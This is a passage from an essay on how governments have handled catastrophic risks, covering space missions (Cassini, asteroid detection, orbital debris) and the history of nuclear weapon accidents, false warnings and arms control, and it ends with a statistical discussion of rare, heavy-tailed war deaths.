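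Cassini, which NASA launched to Saturn in October 1997, carried about 72 pounds of plutonium dioxide. NASA estimated the chance that a launch failure would release some of it at roughly 1 in 500 or less, depending on the stage of the launch, and expected such releases to be small. The spacecraft also had to pass within about 730 miles of the Earth in August 1999 to gain speed, and this was more controversial. NASA estimated the chance of an accidental re-entry at less than one in a million. In 1995 it expected that such an accident would cause about 2,300 cancer deaths worldwide over fifty years, but by 1997 it had lowered its estimate to 120. The physicist Michio Kaku, who opposed the mission, thought the number of deaths could exceed 200,000.

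Even Kaku's figure is far below ten million deaths, so Cassini did not threaten a catastrophe as this comparison defines it. The estimated number of deaths fell by a factor of nearly 20 in two years, which suggests that the estimates were unreliable. The estimate of the chance of re-entry was probably better. Until shortly before the flyby, NASA kept Cassini on a course that would miss the Earth by thousands of miles, so most breakdowns would have left it on a harmless path. To hit the Earth, it would have needed a push of about the right size in about the right direction. Engineers can calculate a spacecraft's path very accurately, but they cannot be sure they have thought of everything that might change it. Downer made the same objection to reliability estimates in general.

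Cassini needed approval under a directive that President Carter issued in 1977. The directive covered experiments that people alleged to be dangerous, even if the agency was confident that the allegation was wrong. NASA had to convene a panel from NASA, the Defense Department and the Energy Department to evaluate the danger, and the panel's report went to the White House science office. The office approved the launch twelve days before it took place.

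This was a much better arrangement than Apollo's, because someone outside NASA had to approve the launch. The White House does not seem to have refused any launch under the directive, so it is hard to know how much difference this made. Perhaps NASA fixed the problems before asking for approval, or perhaps refusing to launch a finished spacecraft worth billions of dollars was never realistic. In 2019 President Trump replaced the nuclear part of the process with rules that let the head of the agency approve many launches without the White House.

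### Asteroids

According to *Astronomy*, an asteroid more than a kilometer wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years and could kill people all over the world. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of these near-Earth asteroids within ten years, and it reached that goal just a few years late. By August 2025 astronomers had found 874 of them, with about 50 left to find, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). No known asteroid wider than 140 meters has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. If each undiscovered large asteroid is about as likely to hit the Earth as the others once seemed, the yearly chance of an unexpected hit has fallen from one in 500,000 to about one in nine million.

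The asteroid search is probably the best example of an aerospace agency managing a true catastrophic risk, and it came before any harm. It was also relatively cheap. The search can't prevent an impact by itself, but it has shown that the danger from most of these asteroids is negligible for now, and it could give decades of warning about a dangerous one.

NASA has done worse with smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told the agency to find 90% of those at least 140 meters wide by 2020 but authorized no extra money for the job. NASA had found about 10% by 2014, according to Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014), and about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

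In June 2020 an asteroid between 50 and 200 meters wide passed closer than the Moon, and astronomers didn't discover it until afterward. An asteroid that size hits Earth only about once in 20,000 years, but it could destroy a large city. The NASA Office of Inspector General estimates that an impact would release 200 megatons of energy, enough to level buildings more than 12 miles away.

Regulation can't stop an asteroid, so the main decisions are about funding. In May 2025 NASA's planetary defense office had one full-time civil servant, assisted by a contractor. Tight budgets delayed the launch of its new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, from 2026 to 2028 and raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The telescope should reach the 90% goal after 10 to 12 years of operation, around 2040, two decades late.

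NASA has also practiced moving an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid, at about 14,000 miles per hour. Neither body threatened the Earth. The impact shortened Dimorphos's nearly 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Other asteroids may respond differently. The Washington Times (2026) reports that no deflection spacecraft is ready to launch, so the method would help only with several years of warning.

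The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered it in December 2024. It is about 60 meters wide, too small to threaten civilization but large enough to devastate a city. By the end of January, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 was above 1%, the level at which an international network of astronomers had agreed to notify governments, and the network did so. The estimate rose to 3.1% on February 18, 2025, and then fell to almost nothing within a week.

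The chance of an impact rose and then fell because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid would be, not because anyone had made a mistake. Astronomers calculate a long band of places where the asteroid might be in 2032, and the chance of an impact is roughly the share of that band that the Earth covers. Each new observation shortens the band, so while the Earth is still inside it, the Earth covers a larger share and the chance rises. Once the band is short enough to lie entirely to one side of the Earth, the chance drops to about zero. In most false alarms of this kind, the chance will therefore rise before it falls.

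Astronomers published each estimate as it changed, and because the threshold for passing on a warning was set at 1%, nobody had to decide under pressure whether the risk was serious enough. The FAA had no comparable rule when its own analysts predicted 15 more crashes of the 737 MAX. But passing on an asteroid warning is much easier than grounding a company's best-selling airplane, and nobody has yet had to pay for a deflection mission.

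### Orbital debris

In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that satellite collisions could start to feed on themselves. When two satellites collide they break into fragments, and each fragment can hit something else. If the number of objects in a range of orbits doubles, the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples, and so does the rate of collisions. The thin air at those heights slows objects and brings them down, but it removes only a certain share each year. A simple version of the argument is

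yearly change in N = L + kaN² − bN

where N is the number of objects, L is how many more operators leave in orbit each year, a measures how often any two objects collide, k is the number of dangerous fragments from each collision, and b is the share that air drag removes. Once N is greater than b/(ka), the debris keeps increasing even if launches stop. Real models also have to allow for the size and height of each object, because a small fragment does less damage than a dead satellite and may fall much sooner.

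The cascade would take decades. In the worst case, it would make some of the most useful orbits too dangerous to use for generations, and people would lose many of the satellites used for weather forecasts, communications and monitoring crops. That would be very expensive and would kill some people, but it is unlikely to kill ten million. There is no accepted estimate of its probability. In a 2013 study, six space agencies projected that debris in low orbit would increase by 30% over 200 years, with a major collision every five to nine years, even if 90% of spacecraft followed the disposal guidelines and nothing more exploded.

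Some of what Kessler and Cour-Palais predicted has already happened. In February 2009 a working American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided over Siberia, producing about 2,000 fragments large enough to track. In 2025 the European Space Agency counted about 40,000 tracked objects in orbit, about 11,000 of them working satellites. It also estimated that orbit held more than 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than a centimeter, which is big enough to disable a satellite.

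NASA acted early on one part of the problem. In the 1970s, leftover fuel caused several used stages of its Delta rockets to explode in orbit. Once investigators understood the cause, operators began burning off the fuel at the end of each flight, which largely ended those explosions. The change cost very little, and no one had to give up a mission.

Binding rules took much longer. The standard practices the government adopted in 2001 call for satellites in low orbit to come down within 25 years of finishing their work, but agencies can approve their own exceptions. The strictest American rule comes from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio and television. Since September 2024, newly launched commercial satellites that need the commission's permission to operate in low orbit must come down within five years of finishing their work. The commission also regulates satellites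 in much higher orbits, and in 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old one at too low an altitude. The fine was small for a company with billions in revenue.

The commission can therefore refuse an American company, but not NASA, the Pentagon or a foreign government that doesn't serve the American market, so even a very good American regulator could not solve the debris problem alone. China, for example, created more than 3,000 trackable fragments when it destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007.

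### What four cases can show

Four cases are a very small sample, and writers pick them because they are well documented and interesting. A different choice could make the record look better or worse. A favorable example is from the early 1970s, when the Department of Transportation paid for a large study of whether supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, before there was a fleet of them. An unfavorable one is from 1962, when the military set off a nuclear weapon in space and the radiation disabled several satellites, including Britain's first.

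The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the agencies managed these risks well. Only lunar microbes and asteroids could plausibly have killed ten million people, and neither was likely to do so in the past sixty years even if NASA had done nothing. How the agencies acted on the information they had is better evidence, and it shows that NASA treated its two most extreme risks very differently. It found nearly all the large asteroids, but it compromised the quarantine for lunar microbes to keep to its schedule.

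The simplest explanation is that looking for asteroids never threatened to delay anything NASA badly wanted to do, while a proper quarantine might have made it lose the race to the Moon. The plutonium case fits less well, because the agencies accepted heavier and more complicated generators to contain the fuel, although they had no deadline like Kennedy's. The explanation also agrees with the accident investigations, in which agencies struggled to act on a warning when doing so meant stopping something. With so few cases, it is only a plausible guess.

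Bringing rocks back from Mars would be a good test of how a space agency weighs a quarantine against a deadline. Mars is more likely to have life than the Moon was, and Deccan Herald reports that NASA has been planning how to contain samples from the start. In January 2026, Congress stopped funding the existing mission to collect them. China plans to bring back its own samples around 2031, so the next agency to face this decision may not be American.

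## The record of managing nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no bomb or warhead has ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The world's stockpile has shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The United States and Russia hold more than 10,500 of those, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026).

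Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see the record of managing nuclear weapons as a great success. They write that the world prevented the use and spread of its deadliest weapons, and that today's policymakers can hope for only a fraction of that success with AI. Governments deserve less credit for shrinking the stockpile than for the other achievements, because they had built it themselves. The United States alone had more than 31,000 warheads in 1967.

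People who take a darker view of this record point to the accidents and false alarms. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and American warning systems have several times falsely reported Soviet attacks. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research group that gets government documents declassified, says the world has been lucky.

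### What can go wrong

The two sides are often arguing about different kinds of nuclear disaster. An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody intended, for example after a plane crash. In a mistaken launch, someone fires weapons because of a false warning or without permission. In a deliberate war, leaders use the weapons knowing what they are doing.

Preventing accidental detonations is the only part of managing nuclear weapons that resembles aviation safety. In both, engineers can look for and fix faults that might make a machine do something its designers didn't want. A mistaken launch or a deliberate war could happen even if the missiles worked perfectly.

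A single accidental detonation would probably kill far fewer than ten million people, but it could still start a catastrophe. Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, warned in a 1959 study that people might mistake an accident for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 with a severe fuel leak broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. It dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of nearly four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

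To use one of these bombs, the crew would first remove safety pins and turn an electrical switch from "safe" to "arm". As the bomb left the aircraft, rods would pull out of it and start a generator. A pressure switch would detect that the bomb was falling, a timer would run for 42 seconds, and batteries would come on. When the nose hit the ground, another switch would send the signal to fire.

One of the Goldsboro bombs went through nearly all of this by itself. The twisting bomb bay pulled out its pins. As it fell, its parachute opened and its timer ran to the end, and it sent the firing signal when it landed. But the arm/safe switch was still at "safe", so the circuit that sets off the explosives had never charged.

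The other bomb's parachute failed, and it hit the ground before its timer had finished. Investigators found its switch pointing to "arm". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the impact had turned the indicator but also broken the electrical contacts, so this bomb was not close to exploding.

Engineers still disagree about how to describe what happened. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film in which one engineer gives both accounts, that the bomb worked as designed and that only one switch, the one that did not operate, prevented a nuclear explosion. Another engineer in the film says the same kind of switch had operated by accident in some thirty other incidents. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told officials in 1963 that the country had escaped an explosion through "literally the failure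 of two wires to cross".

Sandia's Parker Jones concluded in 1969 that three of the four safety devices had failed on a nuclear bomb that fell from a B-52 breaking up in midair, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) recounts. Several of the steps meant to distinguish an attack from an accident only detected that the bomb had fallen out of an aircraft, which happens in both cases. This was a common-cause failure, so multiplying the odds for each device would have greatly overstated the bomb's safety. The remaining switch needed only 28 volts to move to "arm", and torn wires in the aircraft might have supplied them. Nobody can say how likely that was, because the thirty known incidents are reported without the number of switches in service, and few of those switches had been through anything like a crash.

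### Palomares and Thule

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker while refueling above the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died, and four hydrogen bombs fell. Three came down on land, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the village and its fields. (Two is the Pentagon's count; the National Security Archive says three.) The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the Navy took about eighty days to find and raise it. While it was missing, Air Force press officers called it "the thing that is not a bomb" because their orders did not let them admit that it existed.

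The crash at Thule two years later also set off the bombs' conventional explosives. It happened because foam cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent caught fire.

One-point safety was the safeguard that worked in both crashes. To cause a nuclear explosion, the explosives around a bomb's core must go off at several points almost simultaneously, so that they squeeze the core evenly. A crash or fire usually sets them off at only one point. A weapon is one-point safe if an explosion that starts at one point has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield larger than four pounds of TNT. One-point safety does not stop plutonium from spreading, and at Palomares and Thule the plutonium harmed the land of people who had no say in the flights.

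The disputes over these crashes are mostly about their consequences. Some airmen who cleaned up the sites blamed the plutonium for later cancers. In 2022 Congress made it easier for them to get veterans' benefits, although that doesn't establish what caused any particular illness. A BBC report suggested that one of the Thule bombs might still be missing. The Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen argues that all four broke up and that the only part searchers didn't find was a piece of uranium from one of them. The National Security Archive finds his case convincing.

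### Damascus, 1980

On September 18, 1980, an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. It fell about 80 feet, bounced, and punctured the missile's fuel tank. Early the next morning the fuel exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The explosion threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, and it landed near the entrance to the site.

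Nothing in the silo stopped a falling tool from reaching the missile, and the Air Force had no adequate procedure for this kind of leak. It also had plenty of warning that the Titan II was dangerous to maintain. A fire in another Arkansas silo had killed 53 workers in 1965, and a leak in Kansas had killed two airmen in 1978.

The warhead did not detonate or leak radioactive material. The Air Force maintained that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, but some Sandia engineers were less confident. In the 1970s they had put the B53, a bomb with a closely related design, on a list of four weapons whose safety needed urgent attention.

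### What the crashes do to the aerospace record

Three of these accidents were bomber crashes and the other was a missile explosion, so they count against the claim that the government managed aerospace well. Each time, the vehicle failed and preventing a nuclear explosion depended on the warhead's design. This is the reverse of what people would expect from the usual contrast between safe aviation and dangerous nuclear weapons.

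The bomber crashes were also predictable. In the early 1960s, the Air Force kept about a dozen armed B-52s in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. That adds up to about 105,000 flight hours a year. Over the B-52's career, the Air Force has lost roughly one per 100,000 flight hours, so at that rate it would lose about one armed bomber a year. It lost four on such flights between January 1961 and January 1968: the three described above, and one that ran out of fuel near Yuba City, California, in March 1961. If B-52s had been as safe as American airliners were in 2010, the Air Force would have lost about one every 160 years with the same amount of flying.

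Refueling heavy bombers in midair can't be made as safe as flying an airliner. But the Air Force chose to put nuclear weapons, which must not detonate in any crash, on bombers that crashed fairly often. Better aviation safety would have reduced the risk of an accidental detonation a great deal, though it would have done much less to prevent mistaken launches or deliberate war.

### Making the weapons safer

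Early atomic bombs had a simple safeguard: the crew kept the nuclear core separate and inserted it when needed. In the late 1950s the military switched to sealed weapons with the core already inside, because these could be used immediately. Most later safety measures dealt with problems that this change had created or made worse.

| Measure | What it guards against | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | A crash or fire sets off the explosives at one point | A goal from the late 1950s, with a numerical standard in 1968 |
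| Two-person rule | Someone acting alone | In the bomber force by 1959 |
| Locks that need a code | Theft, or use without permission | Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in 1962 |
| End of armed airborne alert | Crashes of armed bombers | 1968 |
| Strong and weak links | Stray electricity and fire | In service from 1977 |
| Less sensitive explosives | Plutonium scattered by a crash or fire | In service from the late 1970s |

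Strong and weak links are the best remedy for what went wrong at Goldsboro. A strong link keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of pulses, which a torn wire is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part the weapon cannot work without, designed to fail in a fire before the strong link does.

After Thule, according to the National Security Archive, officials set a standard that the yearly chance of an accidental detonation be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. That is one in ten billion per weapon. American weapons have had something like a million years of combined service without an accidental nuclear explosion, but confirming the standard would take about 30,000 times as many. Downer's objection to one-in-a-billion claims about aircraft systems therefore applies even more strongly here. William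 Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for some thirty years, wrote in an internal history that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

### Why the military resisted

The military needed weapons that would always work when the President ordered their use and never otherwise. These aims conflict because every lock or extra switch that prevents an unwanted explosion might also prevent an intended one, and an enemy who thinks the weapons won't work is harder to deter. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, wrote in 1959 of finding "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

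Much of the resistance to coded locks came from a serious argument that they could delay or prevent a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that commanders set the codes for the Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that the locks wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable locks until 1997, partly because an order with a code might not reach a submerged submarine during a war.

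A worse reason for delay was that some officers and officials took safety proposals as criticism. The National Security Archive, which published Stevens's history, describes how Sandia engineers invented a device that would complete a weapon's arming only after it sensed a real launch or drop. The engineers called these devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied angrily that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that the government should retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon, but the response was mostly delay. When the engineers showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, some of the officials took it as an attack on their management.

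Sandia's engineers couldn't calculate how unsafe the older weapons were. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were acceptable because no weapon had detonated by accident. NASA reasoned about eroded O-rings in much the same way. The lack of an accidental detonation is a poor argument for the safety of a weapon that may never have been through a serious fire.

One of the worst cases was a short-range missile that B-52s carried while waiting on the runway. Pentagon and Energy Department officials evaded questions about its warhead during the 1980s. In 1990, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime. He acted after the directors of the weapons laboratories had testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* had reported the problem. Unlike aviation, the arsenal had no independent investigator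 whose job was to publish such findings, so the engineers depended on senators and reporters.

But the officers were not all on one side. When Stevens objected that the Army's computerized drills for the Pershing II missile could lead to an uncontrolled launch, an Army captain, John Wagner, found the solution, a device in the first stage that needed a coded signal.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

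None of these devices would stop a president from ordering a nuclear attack because of a false warning. American satellites and radars sent missile warnings through computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. By the late 1970s, the satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Much of that time would go to confirming the attack and reaching the president, who might have three to seven minutes to decide.

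On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Test software that simulated an attack had entered the live warning system. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, so officers called off the alert within minutes.

The press reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request was turned down for lack of funds.

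The date of the most famous part of the story may also be wrong. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called back to say there were 2,200. In this account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when he learned it was a false alarm. Historians now doubt that this happened in November, when the warning came in the morning during working hours. The account fits better with the following June.

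On June 3, 1980, a 46-cent computer chip failed and caused another false alarm. NORAD constantly sent routine messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Commanders saw reports of 2 incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off for reasons that remain unclear. The satellites and radars again showed no missiles. This time NORAD did not launch its fighters, which suggests it had learned from the November false alarm.

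Three days later there was another false warning of a missile attack, while NORAD was running the computers to find the fault. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, reports that some bomber crews had started their engines but the President's command post had not moved.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that another malfunction might well cause another false alert, and that the country had to keep its confidence in the people who ran the system. Those people did well in all three cases. But it was easier for them to doubt the screens because no crisis was under way that would explain a surprise attack. The same display would have been harder to dismiss during a confrontation or while the Soviets were testing missiles.

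Avoiding nuclear war also depended on the Soviets making correct decisions. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and go on alert themselves. An official said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's. In September 1983 sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to report American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. No American regulator could have inspected that system. Aviation differs because bad software at one airline usually can't make a foreign airline's plane crash.

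### Sagan's test of two theories

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used the nuclear arsenal to test two theories about accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning that a system's design makes them bound to happen eventually. They occur in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated.

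High reliability theorists were more hopeful. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with few accidents, and many of their best examples came from aviation, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they thought important, such as redundancy, giving authority to people close to the danger, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses.

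American nuclear weapons looked like a good case for the hopeful theory. The government had spent a great deal on their safety, and there had been no accidental detonation or war. If the problems Perrow described turned up even there, Sagan reasoned, that would be strong evidence for Perrow's view. So he searched the archives for near misses and for what the organizations had learned from them.

He found many near misses that outsiders had not known about. The bomber that crashed at Thule had been circling to watch the base's missile warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, the bomber's crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. But if the bomber had crashed on the radar and a bomb had detonated, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once and seen signs of a nuclear explosion, so the extra safeguard could itself have caused a false warning of war.

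Sagan also found evidence that the organizations learned poorly from their mistakes. On October 28, 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey mistakenly reported that Cuba had launched a missile at Florida. Operators had been running a test tape when a satellite came into view. Seventeen years later, test data again got into the warning system. In *Limits of safety*, a summary of his findings, Sagan blames hidden common-cause failures among redundant devices, tight coupling, and the narrow interests of people inside the organizations, who have reasons not to examine their own mistakes too closely.

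The arrangement that Sagan criticizes also helped to end a false alarm in November 1961. The bomber headquarters lost contact with NORAD and with the warning radars, although several supposedly independent lines connected them. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, which had failed. Crews at American bomber bases started their engines. Headquarters then reached a B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew reported that there had been no attack.

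Todd La Porte, one of the high reliability researchers, objected that Sagan had set up a straw man. He and his colleagues had described how some organizations do unusually well, and had not claimed that any organization could prevent every accident. A deeper problem is that Perrow's theory doesn't say when an accident must happen by, so it is compatible with sixty or even six hundred years without one. Sagan partly avoids this problem by testing what the theory predicts about near misses and learning.

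His evidence is quite convincing that redundancy sometimes failed as Perrow expected and that the organizations learned slowly and defensively, but it doesn't show that a disaster was likely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the findings about highly reliable organizations are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. That is a reason to be cautious about copying air traffic control. Controllers can normally keep aircraft miles apart, so that a mistake with one doesn't affect another, but a missile warning system has to combine all its information within minutes.

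### Robustness or luck?

A near miss can be evidence that a system has enough safeguards, because one of them worked, or that it has too few, because only one did. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued for the more reassuring reading in a 2017 review of famous close calls. He concluded that most were not very close, since many steps still separated them from an explosion or a war.

A more useful question is how many safeguards were left in each case and whether somebody had designed them for that kind of failure. One-point safety held at Palomares and Thule because engineers had designed it into the bombs. Repeating those crashes would probably give the same result, so that safeguard was robust. At Goldsboro, the country was partly lucky. The last switch was also there on purpose, but it was easy to trip, and a modification that would have made the bomb safer had been approved a year earlier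 but had not reached these two bombs. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 left several steps before a launch, but the country was lucky that they came during relatively calm weeks.

None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but that is too few accidents to show that the chance of an explosion was low. At the usual 95% confidence, the record is compatible with a chance of up to about 9% per accident. The real limit is higher, because many of the early bombs had no core in them and could not have caused a nuclear explosion, so those accidents are not evidence of safety. The chance was probably much lower than 9%, but the evidence for that is the weapons' engineering.

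Accidents of this kind have been far rarer since 1980, mainly because the military stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers and retired its most dangerous weapons. In 2007, however, the Air Force flew six cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they carried nuclear warheads, and left them without proper guards for hours, a mistake that safety devices on the weapons could do little to prevent.

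### Deliberate war and the end of New START

Preventing a deliberate war depends on deterrence, diplomacy and the judgment of a few leaders. The kind of engineering that makes airliners safe is almost no help. The closest thing to regulation is arms control, in which each country agrees to limits and lets its rival check that it is complying.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an American report that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024.

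In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the treaty expired without an American reply, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, and that China refuses to take part. Russia wants any new agreement to take British and French weapons into account.

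The first agreement limiting long-range missiles ran out in 1977, and the Senate never ratified its successor, though the two countries followed the successor's limits informally for several years. News reports were therefore a little too simple when they said, as they often did, that the expiry of New START left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in half a century. The two countries may be following limits informally again, since Russia repeated a week after the treaty expired that it would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026). But each government now has to rely on its own intelligence to know whether the other is doing so, and either could put more warheads on its existing missiles fairly quickly.

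American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on February 23 and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day (Fakti.bg, 2026). Seven months later the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement treaty should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). In February the United States and Russia also agreed to restore a high-level dialogue between their armed forces, suspended since 2021, and this may have done more for safety than a new treaty would have. Limits on the number of warheads do little to prevent a mistaken launch, and a few hundred warheads are enough for a catastrophe, but officers who can talk to each other might clear up a false alarm.

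On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). They also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and promised no cuts, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the statement in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

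## How to compare frequent small losses with rare enormous ones

The average of past losses is a good guide to the risk of flying but a very poor guide to the risk of nuclear war. Since August 1945, accidents to US airliners have killed thousands of people, while nobody has died in a nuclear attack. Judged by those deaths alone, nuclear weapons would be safer than airliners, which hardly anyone believes.

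### Why airline averages settle

An airliner crash can kill the people on board and some people on the ground, so the loss from any one crash is limited. Crashes are also nearly independent, since a crash in Denver doesn't make one in Chicago more likely. A design fault can link them, as it did with the 737 MAX, but regulators can ground the model after one or two crashes. When losses are limited and independent, their average soon becomes reliable, and quadrupling the number of flights halves the typical error.

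Fatal accidents involving the jets that Boeing tracks have killed an average of 47 people on board. Leaving out the worst accident, the Tenerife collision, would lower that average by less than one death.

War deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few wars account for most of them. The Second World War accounts for about half of all battle deaths in wars between states since 1823, so leaving it out would roughly halve the average death toll per war.

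Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a formula called a power law to 95 such wars that began between 1823 and 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, his result implies that

chance that a war kills at least x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

Multiplying x by ten multiplies the chance by 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3. A war that kills at least ten million people is therefore about 30% as likely as one that kills at least a million. Because the bigger wars are ten times as deadly and 30% as common, they account for about three times as many deaths in total. Each further tenfold increase in size adds more deaths than the one before, so if nothing limited the size of a war, the average death toll would be infinite.

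Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law but kept their real average. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be about seven inches tall. Someone measuring people at random could go a very long time without meeting a giant and would greatly underestimate the average.

In reality no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used this limit to estimate a finite average from 565 conflicts over 2,000 years. They transformed each death toll Y with

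φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll they counted and H is the world's population. The formula hardly changes the toll of any war so far, but it stretches tolls close to the world's population toward infinity. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched numbers and then converted the result back. For the larger conflicts, scaled up to the population of 2015, the average in the historical record was 17.7 million deaths, while their estimate of the true average was 36.9 million. The record is too low because the worst wars the curve allows haven't happened yet. Their estimate depends on the curve holding for wars far worse than any on record, which nobody can check.

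### What a long peace shows

Historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers have not fought each other in a major war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that it is part of a real, centuries-long decline in violence, with causes such as trade, democracy and changing attitudes to war.

Cirillo and Taleb reply that the peace is too short to show any change. In their data, conflicts that killed at least ten million people began on average 133 years apart. If such wars come at random at that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one is about 54%. Scaling the death tolls of past wars to today's population, as Pinker does, shortens the average gap to 52 years, but the chance of going 81 years without one is still 21%.

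Clauset tested the same idea with smaller wars, counting any with more than 26,625 battle deaths. Such a war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. The postwar rate would have to continue for about another hundred years before the peace became statistically convincing.

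Another difficulty is that people picked 1945 as the starting date after seeing what followed, and any count that starts just after the worst war in history is likely to look peaceful. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, compares this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the bullet holes.

But a test that needs another century of data can't rule out a real improvement either. Large wars began half as often after 1940 as before, and if the true risk had halved, Clauset's method would very likely have missed it. He admits that his sample is small and that other research gives substantial evidence of a real trend toward peace. He goes too far in saying that the probability of a large war "appears to have remained constant", because his results fit a halving of the risk about equally well.

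Pinker replied to Taleb that he was describing the past and not claiming that a huge war could no longer happen, so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The length of the peace alone proves very little, so people who think the risk has fallen have to argue from the causes of the peace.

### The worked comparison

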